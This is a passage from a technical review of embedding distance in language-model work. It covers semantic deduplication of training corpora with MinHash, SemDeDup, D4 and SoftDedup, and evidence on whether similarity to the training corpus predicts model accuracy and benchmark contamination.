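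Distance predicted failure when the test mixed sources and the model did worse on the unfamiliar ones, as with summaries of news and chat dialogues. It also predicted failure when the reference set contained only successes, since distance from those successes is likely to indicate failure. When the inputs came from one source and the reference set wasn't restricted to successes, distance was of little use.

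Vazhentsev and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered reference sets while keeping the models, questions and formula the same, which makes their comparison the best evidence for this explanation. Repeating it on Agnimo and colleagues' four tasks would show whether the low scores there come from the distance itself or from a reference set full of failures. The new comparison would have to control for length and use enough reference answers, or fewer dimensions, to give a usable covariance matrix.

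How well distance predicts errors also depends on what counts as a failure. Distance can catch a summary that reads "All images are copyrighted" because it is unlike any normal summary, but it will probably miss one wrong name in a fluent summary. Tests in which most failures are like the first example will favor distance, but as models improve, more of their remaining errors are likely to be in fluent text.

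An operator can check whether hidden-state distance predicts errors in a particular service by grading a few hundred of its outputs. This requires computing the distance's AUROC separately for each source of requests and comparing it with the AUROCs of answer length and answer probability. If the distance's AUROC is high only when the sources are pooled, a rule based on each request's source would work about as well.

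## Semantic deduplication of training corpora

Before training a language model, developers also use embedding distance to find texts that repeat the content of other texts in the corpus. If the embeddings of two texts are too close together, the developers delete one of the texts. Researchers call this semantic deduplication.

The usual deduplication methods compare strings of words and miss many repeats. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that heavily deduplicated corpora still contain paraphrased templates and pages with redundant content, although its own experiments cover only exact repeats. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), these remaining duplicates matter more as models improve. A more capable model computes the same weight updates from two semantic duplicates, so it learns as little from the second as it would from an exact copy.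 The number of such pairs also rises rapidly as corpora grow.

### What string matching misses

The standard method, MinHash, estimates how many n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) two documents share. The measure is Jaccard similarity, $J$, the number of n-grams that appear in both documents divided by the number that appear in either. A program applies a hash function to every n-gram in a document and keeps the smallest value. Two documents have the same smallest value with probability $J$. The program repeats this with many hash functions, sorts the values into $b$ buckets of $r$ values each, and treats two documents as duplicates if every value in at least one bucket matches:

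$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - J^{r})^{b}.$$

*FineWeb2* (2025), a pipeline for web text in many languages, uses runs of five words and 14 buckets of 8 values. These settings catch 92% of pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, but only 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5.

A paraphrase can easily have a similarity of 0 when similarity is measured by shared runs of five words. If someone replaces every fifth word of a text with a synonym, 80% of the words stay the same, but every run of five words contains a change.

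Less obviously, hashing can also miss pages made from one template. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) gives templated advertisements as an example of what hashing catches, since they differ in only a few words, but the result depends on how often those words appear. Suppose two 40-word pages differ only in a person's two-word name. If the name appears once, in the middle, the Jaccard similarity is 0.71 and the settings above catch the pair 63% of the time. If it appears three times, well spaced, the similarity falls to 0.33 and the chance of catching the pair falls to 0.2%.

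In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a 2-trillion-token corpus of English web text and found two main kinds of repeats left after MinHash deduplication. Some pages used the same template with different values filled in, such as salary calculators for each US state, and formed groups of up to hundreds of thousands. Others were copies of the same page crawled at different times, with small updates.

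### How SemDeDup works

The best-known method comes from *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023). It has four steps:

1. Embed every text. For web pages, the researchers used the last token's final hidden state from a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a language model.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters around centers, as in approximate search. The algorithm, k-means, finds the centers by repeatedly moving each one to the average of the embeddings closest to it. The researchers used 11,000 clusters for text.
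3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster. Two texts count as duplicates if it exceeds $1 - \varepsilon$, where the engineer chooses $\varepsilon$.
4. Keep one text from each group of duplicates, by default the one farthest from the cluster's center, and delete the rest.

As a shortcut, the last step of the published pseudocode goes through a cluster's texts in order and deletes each one that is too similar to any earlier text, even one it has already deleted. Suppose three texts lie in a row, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between neighbors and 0.77 between the first and third. With a threshold of 0.9, the pseudocode keeps the first text, deletes the second because it is too similar to the first, and deletes the third because it is too similar to the second. The remaining text closest to the third has a cosine similarity of only 0.77 with it, so the corpus may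 have lost content that no remaining text closely repeats.

### What it costs

Clustering is what makes the method affordable. A corpus of $n$ = 100 million documents has $n^2/2$, or about 5 × 10¹⁵, pairs. With $K$ clusters of equal size, the number of pairs within clusters is

$$K \cdot \frac{(n/K)^2}{2} = \frac{n^2}{2K},$$

which is about 4.5 × 10¹¹ for 11,000 clusters.

Finding the clusters then takes more work than comparing the pairs within them. Each pass of k-means compares every text with every center, which is 1.1 × 10¹² comparisons, and Abbas and colleagues ran 20 passes on text. Engineers can reduce this work by computing the centers from a sample, as Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) did in *D4* with about 100 million of their 600 million documents. Real clusters also vary widely in size. A single cluster of a million templated pages contains 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, more than all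 11,000 equal clusters would contain together.

Clustering misses duplicates that fall into different clusters, because the program never compares them. Abbas and colleagues estimated this loss for images by also comparing each cluster with its 20 nearest clusters. With 50,000 clusters, the method found 94.6% of the duplicates at a threshold that kept 63% of the data, and 89% at a looser threshold that kept 40%. Looser thresholds miss a larger share because they also count pairs that are farther apart as duplicates, and such pairs are more likely to fall into different clusters. The researchers made no such estimate for text.

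Embedding the corpus takes additional computation, which string-based methods avoid. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for building training sets, compared several ways to deduplicate and chose Bloom filters, compact tables that record which strings have already appeared. SemDeDup is easier to run now that NVIDIA includes it in its software for preparing training data, but that version needs GPUs for both embedding and clustering.

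### Large savings on images, small ones on text

SemDeDup's best results are on images. Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on 440 million pairs from the web. When they used SemDeDup to delete half of the pairs and trained for half as long, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%. Deleting 40% at random lowered it to 66.1%. Many images on the web are repeated, and one cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union's flag.

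The gains on text were much smaller. The researchers trained 125-million-parameter language models on parts of C4, whose makers had already removed repeated three-sentence passages. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on a mixed set of other texts. The model trained on all the data scored 47.1.

| Share of data kept | Random deletion | MinHash | SemDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 47.8 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
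| 80% | 50.7 | not tested | 49.0 |
| 20% | 95.1 | not tested | 70.2 |

SemDeDup clearly beats random deletion once it removes a lot of data. Whether it beats MinHash is unclear, because the difference between them at 96% is smaller than the variation between training runs. The paper says that SemDeDup matches MinHash's performance while keeping only 80% of the data, but the paper's figures, 49.0 and 47.3, contradict this.

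The researchers trained every model in the table for one pass over its data, so models with smaller datasets also got less training. When they instead trained on the smaller datasets for several passes, the models matched the perplexity of the model trained on the full dataset with 10% to 15% less compute, which is the fairest estimate of the method's savings on C4.

The tests with 1.3 billion parameters add little evidence. The larger model had a perplexity of 55.7 when trained on the full data, worse than the small model's 47.1. Deleting a random 4% of the data improved the larger model's perplexity to 55.2. Something other than duplicates was limiting these models, and each figure comes from a single run.

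### D4 adds diversity

Tirumala and colleagues wanted a training set that was varied as well as free of duplicates. An earlier method for images deletes the examples closest to the cluster centers, on the theory that models learn least from the most typical examples. On web text, however, templated pages form such dense groups that k-means places many of its centers in them. Their method, D4, therefore runs SemDeDup first, clusters the remaining texts again, and then deletes those closest to the new centers. In the main experiment, SemDeDup kept 75% of the documents and the second step kept a third of those, leaving a quarter of the original set.

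The corpus consisted of Common Crawl pages already deduplicated with MinHash. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so D4 selected its tokens from a source four times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on D4's selection needed 20% fewer steps to reach the perplexity of one trained on random documents, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks was 2% higher at the end of training. The model is still one of the largest in a published test of embedding-based deduplication, but the comparison used only one run of each kind.

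The saving was about 4,300 GPU-hours, or 20% of the training compute, but embedding the 400 billion source tokens took 888 GPU-hours. The net saving was therefore about 16%.

D4 also helped when data was scarce. With a training budget of 40 billion tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained twice on 20 billion selected tokens had a perplexity of 16.10 on text that did not come from web crawls. Training once on 40 billion random tokens gave 16.27, and training twice on 20 billion random tokens gave 16.39.

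The choice of encoder changed what D4 deleted. OPT's last-token embeddings grouped documents by their endings, which helps to find templates but could also group unrelated articles that end with the same email address. The small sentence encoder MiniLM gave better results for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and worse results at 6.7 billion. MiniLM reads only the beginning of a document, and D4 deleted a disproportionate number of long documents when using it.

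### A recipe for a specialized corpus

*ManufactuBERT* (Armingaud and Besançon, 2025) describes a complete procedure at a scale that a small team can repeat. The goal was to train RoBERTa-base further on text about manufacturing.

1. A simple classifier picked 21 million relevant documents, about 10 billion tokens, from the web corpus FineWeb.
2. MinHash removed exact and near-exact copies.
3. MiniLM embedded each document in chunks of 512 tokens, and the average of the chunks became the document's embedding. MiniLM's usual limit is 256 tokens, so unless the researchers raised it, the second half of each chunk had no effect.
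4. SemDeDup sorted the embeddings into 1,000 clusters and deleted documents within a cosine distance of 0.15 of another, which means a cosine above 0.85.

About 4.5 million documents remained, a fifth of the original number. The model trained on them needed 35% fewer steps to match the final score of a model trained on all 21 million on a test of finding manufacturing terms in text. The energy saving was 33% after subtracting the energy that deduplication used.

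The two models performed almost equally well, with average scores of 82.63 and 82.45 on six tasks of this kind and 81.78 and 81.84 on a general language benchmark. The deduplicated corpus mainly made training faster. The comparison does not show how much of that speedup came from the embeddings, because the other model trained on data without any further deduplication, and MinHash alone might have produced most of it.

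Armingaud and Besançon deduplicated single chunks instead of whole documents, and separately used D4 to delete another quarter of the documents. Neither refinement improved the results on the manufacturing terms.

### Setting the threshold

Abbas and colleagues set the similarity threshold by deciding how much data to keep, trying two thresholds on 10% of the clusters, and interpolating to reach that size. The threshold therefore reflects a training budget rather than the point at which two texts stop having the same content. The same target can leave duplicates in a repetitive corpus and remove distinct texts from a varied one. Each new encoder also needs a new threshold, because encoders distribute cosine similarities differently.

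Li, Zhou and colleagues measured how often a high cosine is misleading. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label pairs at each level of similarity, and compared four encoders. Jina-v3 was wrong about more than 40% of the pairs with high cosines, because it gives too much weight to how a text begins. Two Qwen3 encoders also separated duplicates from other pairs poorly. The team chose EmbeddingGemma, which has 300 million parameters. Even with this encoder, many close pairs were not duplicates:

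| Cosine similarity | Wrong matches, one pair | Points per match | Wrong deletions, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 37.5% | 8 | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 34.8% | 7 | 21.9% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 42.2% | 6 | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 54.5% | 5 | 29.7% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 65.8% | 4 | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 71.6% | 3 | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 85.0% | 2 | 44.4% |

At a threshold of 0.95, which other pipelines use, 35% to 55% of the matches in each band are wrong. The error rate is at least a third at every threshold in the table. The errors at the highest similarity scores may come from pages that differ only in a number or a place name, since such changes barely affect the embeddings but a careful reader would count them as different information.

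The team's remedy is to give a document points for each similar document in its cluster and delete it only when the total reaches 10. One match at a similarity of 0.995 and one at 0.91 are enough, as are five matches at 0.91. No single match is enough, except that a separate, stricter threshold applies to documents that the program processes in the same batch. The rule therefore suits templates with many copies. If a text has only one paraphrase in the corpus, the program will usually keep both.

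The error rates in the last column are probably too low. If matches were wrong independently of each other, a document with two matches at 0.95 would have a 0.545² = 29.7% chance that both are wrong, and one with five matches at 0.91 would have a 0.85⁵ = 44.4% chance that all five are. The column gives exactly these two figures, which suggests that the team calculated the rates instead of checking deleted documents. Errors are unlikely to be independent. If a chemistry paper resembles five others only because they all use the same technical terms, all five matches are wrong for the same reason.

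Li, Zhou and colleagues designed the vote to protect technical documents, but by their own counts it deleted these far more often than others. The semantic step reduced the corpus from 7.97 to 6.42 billion documents, and the share on science, technology, engineering and mathematics fell from 25.1% to 19.5%, so it deleted about 37% of the technical documents and 13% of the rest. Some of the deleted technical documents were surely templated, such as online calculators, but the counts don't show how many.

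Semantic deduplication seemed to improve the trained model. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without it had lower accuracy throughout training. The paper shows this only in a graph, and the caption describes the comparison as one between exact and semantic deduplication. If the control corpus also skipped MinHash, part of the gap would be due to MinHash.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

Deletion turns a matter of degree into a yes or no, and this is what makes a badly chosen threshold costly. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, keep every document and make repetitive ones less likely to appear in training. They measure how common a document's wording is with a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it. For a document $x$ with $N$ tokens, the commonness is the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

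$$p(x) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid w_{i-3}, w_{i-2}, w_{i-1})\Big)^{1/N},$$

and the sampling weight is proportional to $(1/p)^T$. The constant $T$ sets how strongly the method favors rare wording. In practice, the researchers sort the documents into 20 groups by commonness and give each group one weight, with the rarest group weighted ten times as heavily as the commonest.

Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens of web text, averaged 36.8% accuracy on 12 tasks with random sampling, 37.4% on a version of the corpus deduplicated with MinHash, and 38.6% with reweighting. The MinHash version came from another project that had also cleaned the text in other ways, so the comparison isn't purely between deleting duplicates and reweighting. On two corpora that had already been strictly deduplicated, reweighting also let models reach the same perplexity in 26% to 39%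 fewer steps.

SoftDedup uses no embeddings, so like MinHash, it does not detect paraphrases. It gives a high weight to a text that repeats a familiar story in unusual words. Its weights could instead be based on density estimated from embeddings, which would lower the weight of paraphrases without deleting any.

*FineWeb2* takes almost the opposite approach. It deletes near-copies with MinHash, then repeats some of the surviving documents, based partly on how many copies each one had. This improved results even in languages where deduplication had helped little or not at all. The number of copies may therefore be useful information, perhaps because people tend to copy pages that are worth reading.

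### What deduplication does to novelty scores

Deduplication changes the reference set for any novelty score computed from the corpus, but it usually changes the distance to the closest text only slightly. If the program deletes a text because its cosine similarity to a retained text is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the two are at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ apart, or 0.32 for $\varepsilon$ = 0.05. The line between them is usually almost perpendicular to the line from the deleted text to a new text, so a new text 0.90 from the deleted text is at most about $\sqrt{0.90^2 + 0.32^2} = 0.95$ from the retained one.

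The main exception is an exact copy of a deleted text. Its distance rises from 0 to as much as 0.32, or 0.55 with the threshold from Armingaud and Besançon. It can be higher if the deleted text was at the end of a chain of deletions. A search of the cleaned corpus therefore can't rule out that the original corpus contained a copy.

The distance to the k-th neighbor can change much more, and it changes most where many web pages are nearly identical. Suppose the corpus has 1,000 hotel pages made from one template and 60 different essays about beekeeping. Deduplication leaves one hotel page and all 60 essays. The table compares a new hotel page from the same template with a new essay about beekeeping.

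| New text | Closest, before | Closest, after | 50th, before | 50th, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel page | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Beekeeping essay | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

At k = 50, deduplication changes the hotel page from by far the more familiar text to the more novel one. Lowering k corrects for random sampling, but it doesn't correct this reversal, because deduplication deleted 99.9% of the hotel pages and none of the essays.

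A density estimated from the deduplicated corpus therefore reflects how many distinct texts lie near a point, not how often such text appears on the web. The number of distinct texts is arguably the better measure of whether a text adds something to a collection, because adding one more hotel page to a thousand similar ones does not make the next any less original. For estimating how often something appeared in a model's training data, the reference set should be the corpus used to train the model, with every repeat counted.

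D4 distorts density further because it deliberately deletes the most typical texts, which makes ordinary web pages look more novel. Tirumala and colleagues found that D4 also raised models' perplexity on held-out text from web crawls, though it lowered perplexity on most other text. In C4, the held-out texts closest to the training data had the lowest perplexity before the selection and showed the largest increase after it. But on mathematics problems and film subtitles, perplexity generally changed most for the texts farthest from the training data.

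Developers can preserve the original frequencies with almost no extra storage by recording, with each surviving text, the number of original texts it represents. A search can then add up these counts from the closest text outward until the total reaches k. In the example, the one remaining hotel page would count as 1,000 texts, and the new page's distance at k = 50 would be 0.22 instead of 0.95.

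## Whether distance from the training corpus predicts accuracy

Many researchers assume that a model does better on tasks that more closely resemble its pretraining corpus. If so, distance from the corpus could predict errors before the model answers. Yauney and colleagues call this assumption the similarity hypothesis, and in 2023 they tested it using entire pretraining corpora as the reference sets.

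### Similarity across tasks

The researchers embedded texts with Sentence-T5, which produces 768-dimensional vectors. For each test example, they computed the cosine similarity with every document in the corpus (365 million in C4) and kept the highest. One example took 74 seconds for C4 and 90 seconds for the Pile, so they used at most 100 examples per task.

The tasks were the multiple-choice ones in BIG-bench Lite, a deliberately varied collection of tests. Pythia-6.9B was trained on the Pile, and T5 v1.1 XL on C4. Flan-T5 XL is a version of T5 trained further on more than 1,800 tasks. The table gives rank correlations between a task's average similarity to the corpus and the model's score on that task, so positive numbers support the hypothesis. The last column measures similarity by comparing how often pairs of adjacent words occur, without using embeddings.

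| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Highest cosine similarity | Word-pair statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| T5 v1.1 XL | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| T5 v1.1 XL | 2 | −0.26 | 0.04 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 2 | −0.13 | 0.64 |

Pythia's correlation of 0.08 has a p-value of 0.778, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large 78% of the time. Averaging over the 1,000 closest documents gave 0.07. An ordinary linear correlation was higher, at 0.39, but chance could easily explain it too (p = 0.132). Because the researchers tested 30 correlations, they required a p-value below 0.0017 (0.05/30). Even the two large correlations for Flan-T5 were above this threshold, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.007.

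Comparing examples within a task should remove the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. In this comparison, the examples that Pythia got right were no closer to the Pile than those it got wrong. For a 3-billion-parameter T5 fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, accuracy on an example was unrelated to the example's similarity to either C4 or the fine-tuning data.

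The measures of similarity didn't agree with one another either. MAUVE, which compares how two collections are spread over the embedding space, used the same Sentence-T5 embeddings as the highest cosine similarity, but the correlation between the two measures was −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile, neither statistically significant. Even with the same encoder, similarity to the corpus therefore depends on the measure used.

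### How a real effect could stay hidden

These results leave open whether similarity has an effect, because the correlations are based on about 16 tasks. Pythia's 0.08 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.55.

Differences in difficulty can also hide an effect. Suppose the accuracy on task $t$ of a model trained on corpus $C$ is

$$a(t, C) = e(t) + b\,s(t, C),$$

where $e$ is how easy the task is, $s$ is its similarity to the corpus, and $b$ is the effect of similarity. If easiness varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, and similarity independently adds variation of 3 points, the correlation between similarity and accuracy is $3/\sqrt{3^2 + 25^2} \approx 0.12$. The effect is real by construction, but a study would need about 540 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

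Yauney and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The benchmarks may all be so similar to web text that the remaining differences are too small to matter. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and similarity may matter more above some size. No pattern can appear, either, when a model fails or solves nearly everything.

The researchers did find a relationship between similarity to the training corpus and accuracy when they kept the task fixed and changed the language. Pythia classified posts as coming from either the bicycle forum or the one on theoretical computer science. It did best in English, and its accuracy mostly fell as the researchers translated more of each post into another language. Accuracy followed the same trend on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. In this experiment they measured similarity by token frequency, not by embeddings,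 so the results aren't evidence for or against embedding distance. A multilingual encoder might give a translation nearly the same embedding as the original, in which case embedding distance wouldn't reflect the shift that lowered accuracy. The token counts also separated English from the other languages but not those languages from one another.

In the before-or-after-noon task, by contrast, similarity stayed nearly the same but accuracy fell to chance in every language. How often the people and numbers in a question occur in the corpus is a more specific predictor than similarity, and other researchers have found that it predicts accuracy on factual questions and arithmetic.

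### Changing the corpus instead of the task

Yauney and colleagues suggested pretraining models on corpora built to be more or less similar to a chosen task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) comes close to that experiment. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), has four steps:

1. Embed the training examples of one or more benchmarks, along with 10 million web documents.
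2. Let each benchmark example rank the documents by cosine similarity, and give each document the best rank it gets from any example.
3. Train a fast word-based classifier to recognize the top 10% of documents.
4. Apply the classifier to the full corpus and keep the best-scoring 10% of its tokens.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens for each target. These are some of the accuracies:

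| Documents chosen for similarity to | ARC-Easy (school science) | TriviaQA (trivia) | WinoGrande (common sense) | MMLU (exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.1% | 25.7% | 66.4% | 48.1% |
| TriviaQA | 76.6% | 48.8% | 65.7% | 42.2% |
| WinoGrande | 69.2% | 21.7% | 72.2% | 27.7% |
| MMLU | 78.6% | 25.3% | 69.7% | 53.0% |

On all ten benchmarks, the model trained on documents matching that benchmark came first or tied for first. But these models could do much worse on other benchmarks. The model trained on documents matching WinoGrande scored barely above 25% on MMLU, which is the score expected from guessing.

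This fits the null result of 2023. Within one row of the table, entries differ mostly because some tests are harder than others, as they did among the BIG-bench tasks. Comparing entries within a column shows the effect of the corpus, because the task is the same.

Scoring documents by their best match to a single benchmark example gave a higher average accuracy on the ten benchmarks (62.2%) than scoring them by their average similarity to all examples (58.2%). The choice of encoder mattered less, as average accuracy ranged from 60.1% to 62.5% across four encoders. The top documents were close only relative to the others, with cosine similarities of about 0.5 to the benchmark examples for which they ranked highest.

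However, the selected documents may differ from the rest in more than topic. Choosing documents that resemble a collection of generated mathematics exercises raised the ten-benchmark average from 56.0% to 60.4%, although those benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, common sense and language. Choosing documents that resemble a varied set of 39 other benchmarks raised it only slightly more, to 60.9%. Some of the benefit may come from text that poses and answers questions, whatever the subject. The experiment also treats each benchmark as a whole, so it doesn't show that the model fails on the particular questions farthest from its corpus.

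### Training on the neighbors of a single text

Hardt and Sun built their index of the Pile to test the effect of closeness one text at a time. For each test text, they retrieved its 50 nearest neighbors and trained the model on them, starting with the closest and usually making one update per neighbor. They then measured how well the model predicted the test text, and reset the model before the next one. They measured prediction in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so a lower number means better prediction.

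For GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, bits per byte over the whole Pile fell to 82% of the original value. Using the text that the model must predict to search for neighbors could give it an unfair hint, so the researchers also searched with the first half of each text and tested on the second half. Bits per byte then fell to 83% of the original value.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 neighbors. The table shows bits per byte after training as a percentage of the original value, so anything above 100% means that training made prediction worse.

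| Model | Learned from the whole Pile? | European Parliament | GitHub code | Mathematics exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | no | 68% | 51% | 75% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | no | 65% | 27% | 72% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | yes | 113% | 73% | 101% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | undisclosed | no result | not tested | 78% |

The test texts are the same distance from the Pile for every model, but the neighbors help some models much more than others. GPT-Neo had already learned from them and gained nothing on two of the three sources. Close text helps when it contains something the model hasn't learned, and distance from a corpus doesn't measure what the model failed to learn from it.

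Hardt and Sun acknowledge that a model can get better at predicting text without giving more right answers. For example, it can save many bits on a code file by learning the file's license notice and indentation style. They also trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on the first half of each test text instead of on neighbors. This lowered bits per byte on code from 1.95 to 1.29, compared with 0.51 for training on neighbors, so patterns within a file explain part of the gain. Training on random files in the same programming language would separate the effect of closeness from that of seeing more code.

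### Neighbors with a different answer

Fine-tuned classifiers allow a more precise question, because every training example has a known label. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, scored each test example $x$ by its average cosine similarity to the five closest training examples:

$$\text{InsSim}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(x, x_i).$$

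They used embeddings from SimCSE, a contrastive encoder, and divided the test examples by whether the closest training example had the same label. The table compares RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the 30% of each group farthest from the training data with its accuracy on the closest 30%.

| Dataset | Same label, far | Same label, close | Different label, far | Different label, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
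| WinoGrande (common sense) | 73.5% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| ANLI (inference, written to fool models) | 63.5% | 67.2% | 60.3% | 49.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 92.5% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 86.4% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.5% | 92.8% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| TweetEval (sentiment) | 96.3% | 98.1% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 97.6% | 99.5% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| AG News (topic) | 98.2% | 98.5% | 73.2% | 65.5% |
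| IMDB (sentiment) | 95.7% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

Closeness went with higher accuracy on all eight datasets when a text and its training neighbor had the same label, but with lower accuracy on five when their labels differed. The researchers suggest that the model applies the neighbor's answer where it doesn't fit. Ambiguous labels are another possible cause, since most of the mismatched pairs they read by hand had an unclear or wrong label.

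The two effects can cancel in a pooled comparison, or even reverse the expected pattern. On ANLI, 65% of the test examples had a closest neighbor with a different label. If that share were the same at every distance, accuracy would be about 6 points lower on the closest examples than on the farthest. An operator doesn't know a new text's label, so they can't tell from the distance whether the closest neighbor makes a correct prediction more or less likely.

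A close neighbor can be useless. In one example, the question is who heads the executive department of West Virginia's government, and the closest training question under SimCSE is who heads the executive branch of "the government". The two questions share a topic and most of their words but have different answers.

Fine-tuning changes which texts count as close. On MNLI, copying the label of the closest example was right 46% of the time with SimCSE embeddings and 89% with embeddings from the fine-tuned model. Guessing gives 33%. The fine-tuned model's neighbors also shared far fewer words with the text. But its embeddings can't independently predict its accuracy, because the model computes its answer from them. If it misclassifies a text, it also places that text among examples with the wrong label.

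### Closeness in topic and closeness in solution

Whether a training text helps with a problem seems to depend on whether both have the same solution. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define a semantic duplicate. A training text is a duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second.

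Such texts can look different. In one of their pairs, the test problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training text asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 makes the first problem a case of the second.

The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data, so the search could miss rare matches. They embedded the 260 GB of text with llama-embed-nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter encoder that ranked second on a standard embedding benchmark at the time. This took about two days on eight GPUs. For two sets of programming problems, MBPP (short exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems), they took matches from the top 0.1% by cosine similarity and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model,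 judge whether each was a duplicate.

The share of pairs that were duplicates rose with cosine similarity, from below 1% under 0.35 to between 60% and 85% above 0.8, where there were few pairs. It rose fastest between 0.4 and 0.7. Li, Zhou and colleagues found far more wrong matches on web pages at even higher cosines, but they used a different encoder and defined duplicates differently.

A high cosine is good evidence of a duplicate, but the closest text often isn't one. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, while 75.9% had at least one among the 100 closest in each dataset. For the simpler MBPP exercises, the closest match was a duplicate 90% of the time. Of the CodeForces duplicates, 63% had the same algorithm as the test problem but a different problem statement. The encoder ranked these among the closest texts, so it picks up some information about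 solutions, but it often ranked other texts higher. Any duplicates outside the top 0.1% would not have reached the judge, so the true share with a different statement may be larger.

To check the judge, the researchers labeled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts posed the same problem. When the training text posed a more general problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces duplicates and 16.5% of the MBPP ones. In each category of non-duplicates, it wrongly labeled at most 5.5% of the pairs as duplicates.

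They conclude that their counts are lower bounds, but in a search this wide, even a low rate of false matches could inflate them. The judge checked up to 500 candidate matches per problem, 100 from each of five datasets. If it wrongly accepted just 0.3% of them, independently, about 78% of problems would seem to have a duplicate even if none did. A check of 190 pairs can't rule out an error rate that low. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, reviewed the accepted pairs and probably removed many errors. The 28.4% figure is less exposed to false matches because it depends on far fewer judgments per problem.

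Developers who look for leaked test problems face the same difficulty. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI used embedding search to check that its models hadn't seen the CodeForces problems in its tests. Inspecting only the closest match for each problem could easily miss a duplicate. OpenAI relied mainly on the date, as all the contests took place after the training data cut-off.

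An encoder can learn to put more weight on solutions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) trains one, SolveRank, to place competition problems close together if their solutions use the same logic, then adds the problems it retrieves to a language model's prompt. On one group of problems, GPT-4o solved 16.67% on the first attempt with SolveRank's examples, while examples chosen by surface similarity helped little or not at all. This evidence is thin because the group may have been very small. GPT-3.5 solved 11.11%, and both figures are whole multiples of one eighteenth. On easy problems, every kind of retrieval gave worse results than no retrieval.

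### Training on duplicates and on close non-duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how duplicates affect accuracy. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on exact or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark's problems, then tested it on the other half. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on the texts in the corpus closest to the benchmark that weren't duplicates. The MuSR problems used here are long murder mysteries with two suspects, and the ZebraLogic problems are logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy on the held-out half, except in the first and last rows, which have no such split.

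| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86.0% to 87.9% | 28.4% to 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Closest non-duplicates | 65.3% and 68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, duplicates raised accuracy by at least 20 points, but the closest non-duplicates barely changed it. The researchers conclude that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gain.

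The comparison is weaker than it looks because even the closest non-duplicates were far from MuSR. The highest cosine between MuSR and the corpus was about 0.4, and the corpus contained no puzzles of that kind. The duplicates were all murder mysteries built like those in the held-out half, and were probably much closer to them in embedding space. The MuSR result is therefore also what one would expect if only distance mattered.

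Part of the gain also came from the worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. With solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the gain was about 16 points instead of 20.

ZebraLogic is a better test of whether topic matters, since most of the closest non-duplicates were also logic puzzles, though much easier ones. Training on them lowered accuracy by 14 points. But semantic duplicates didn't help either, and one kind lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, so sharing the same logical structure wasn't enough to improve accuracy. Olmo 3 had also already been trained on exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic problems. On MBPP, the model scored 4.8 points higher with semantic duplicates than with close non-duplicates, but with about 210 problems, that gap could be due to chance.

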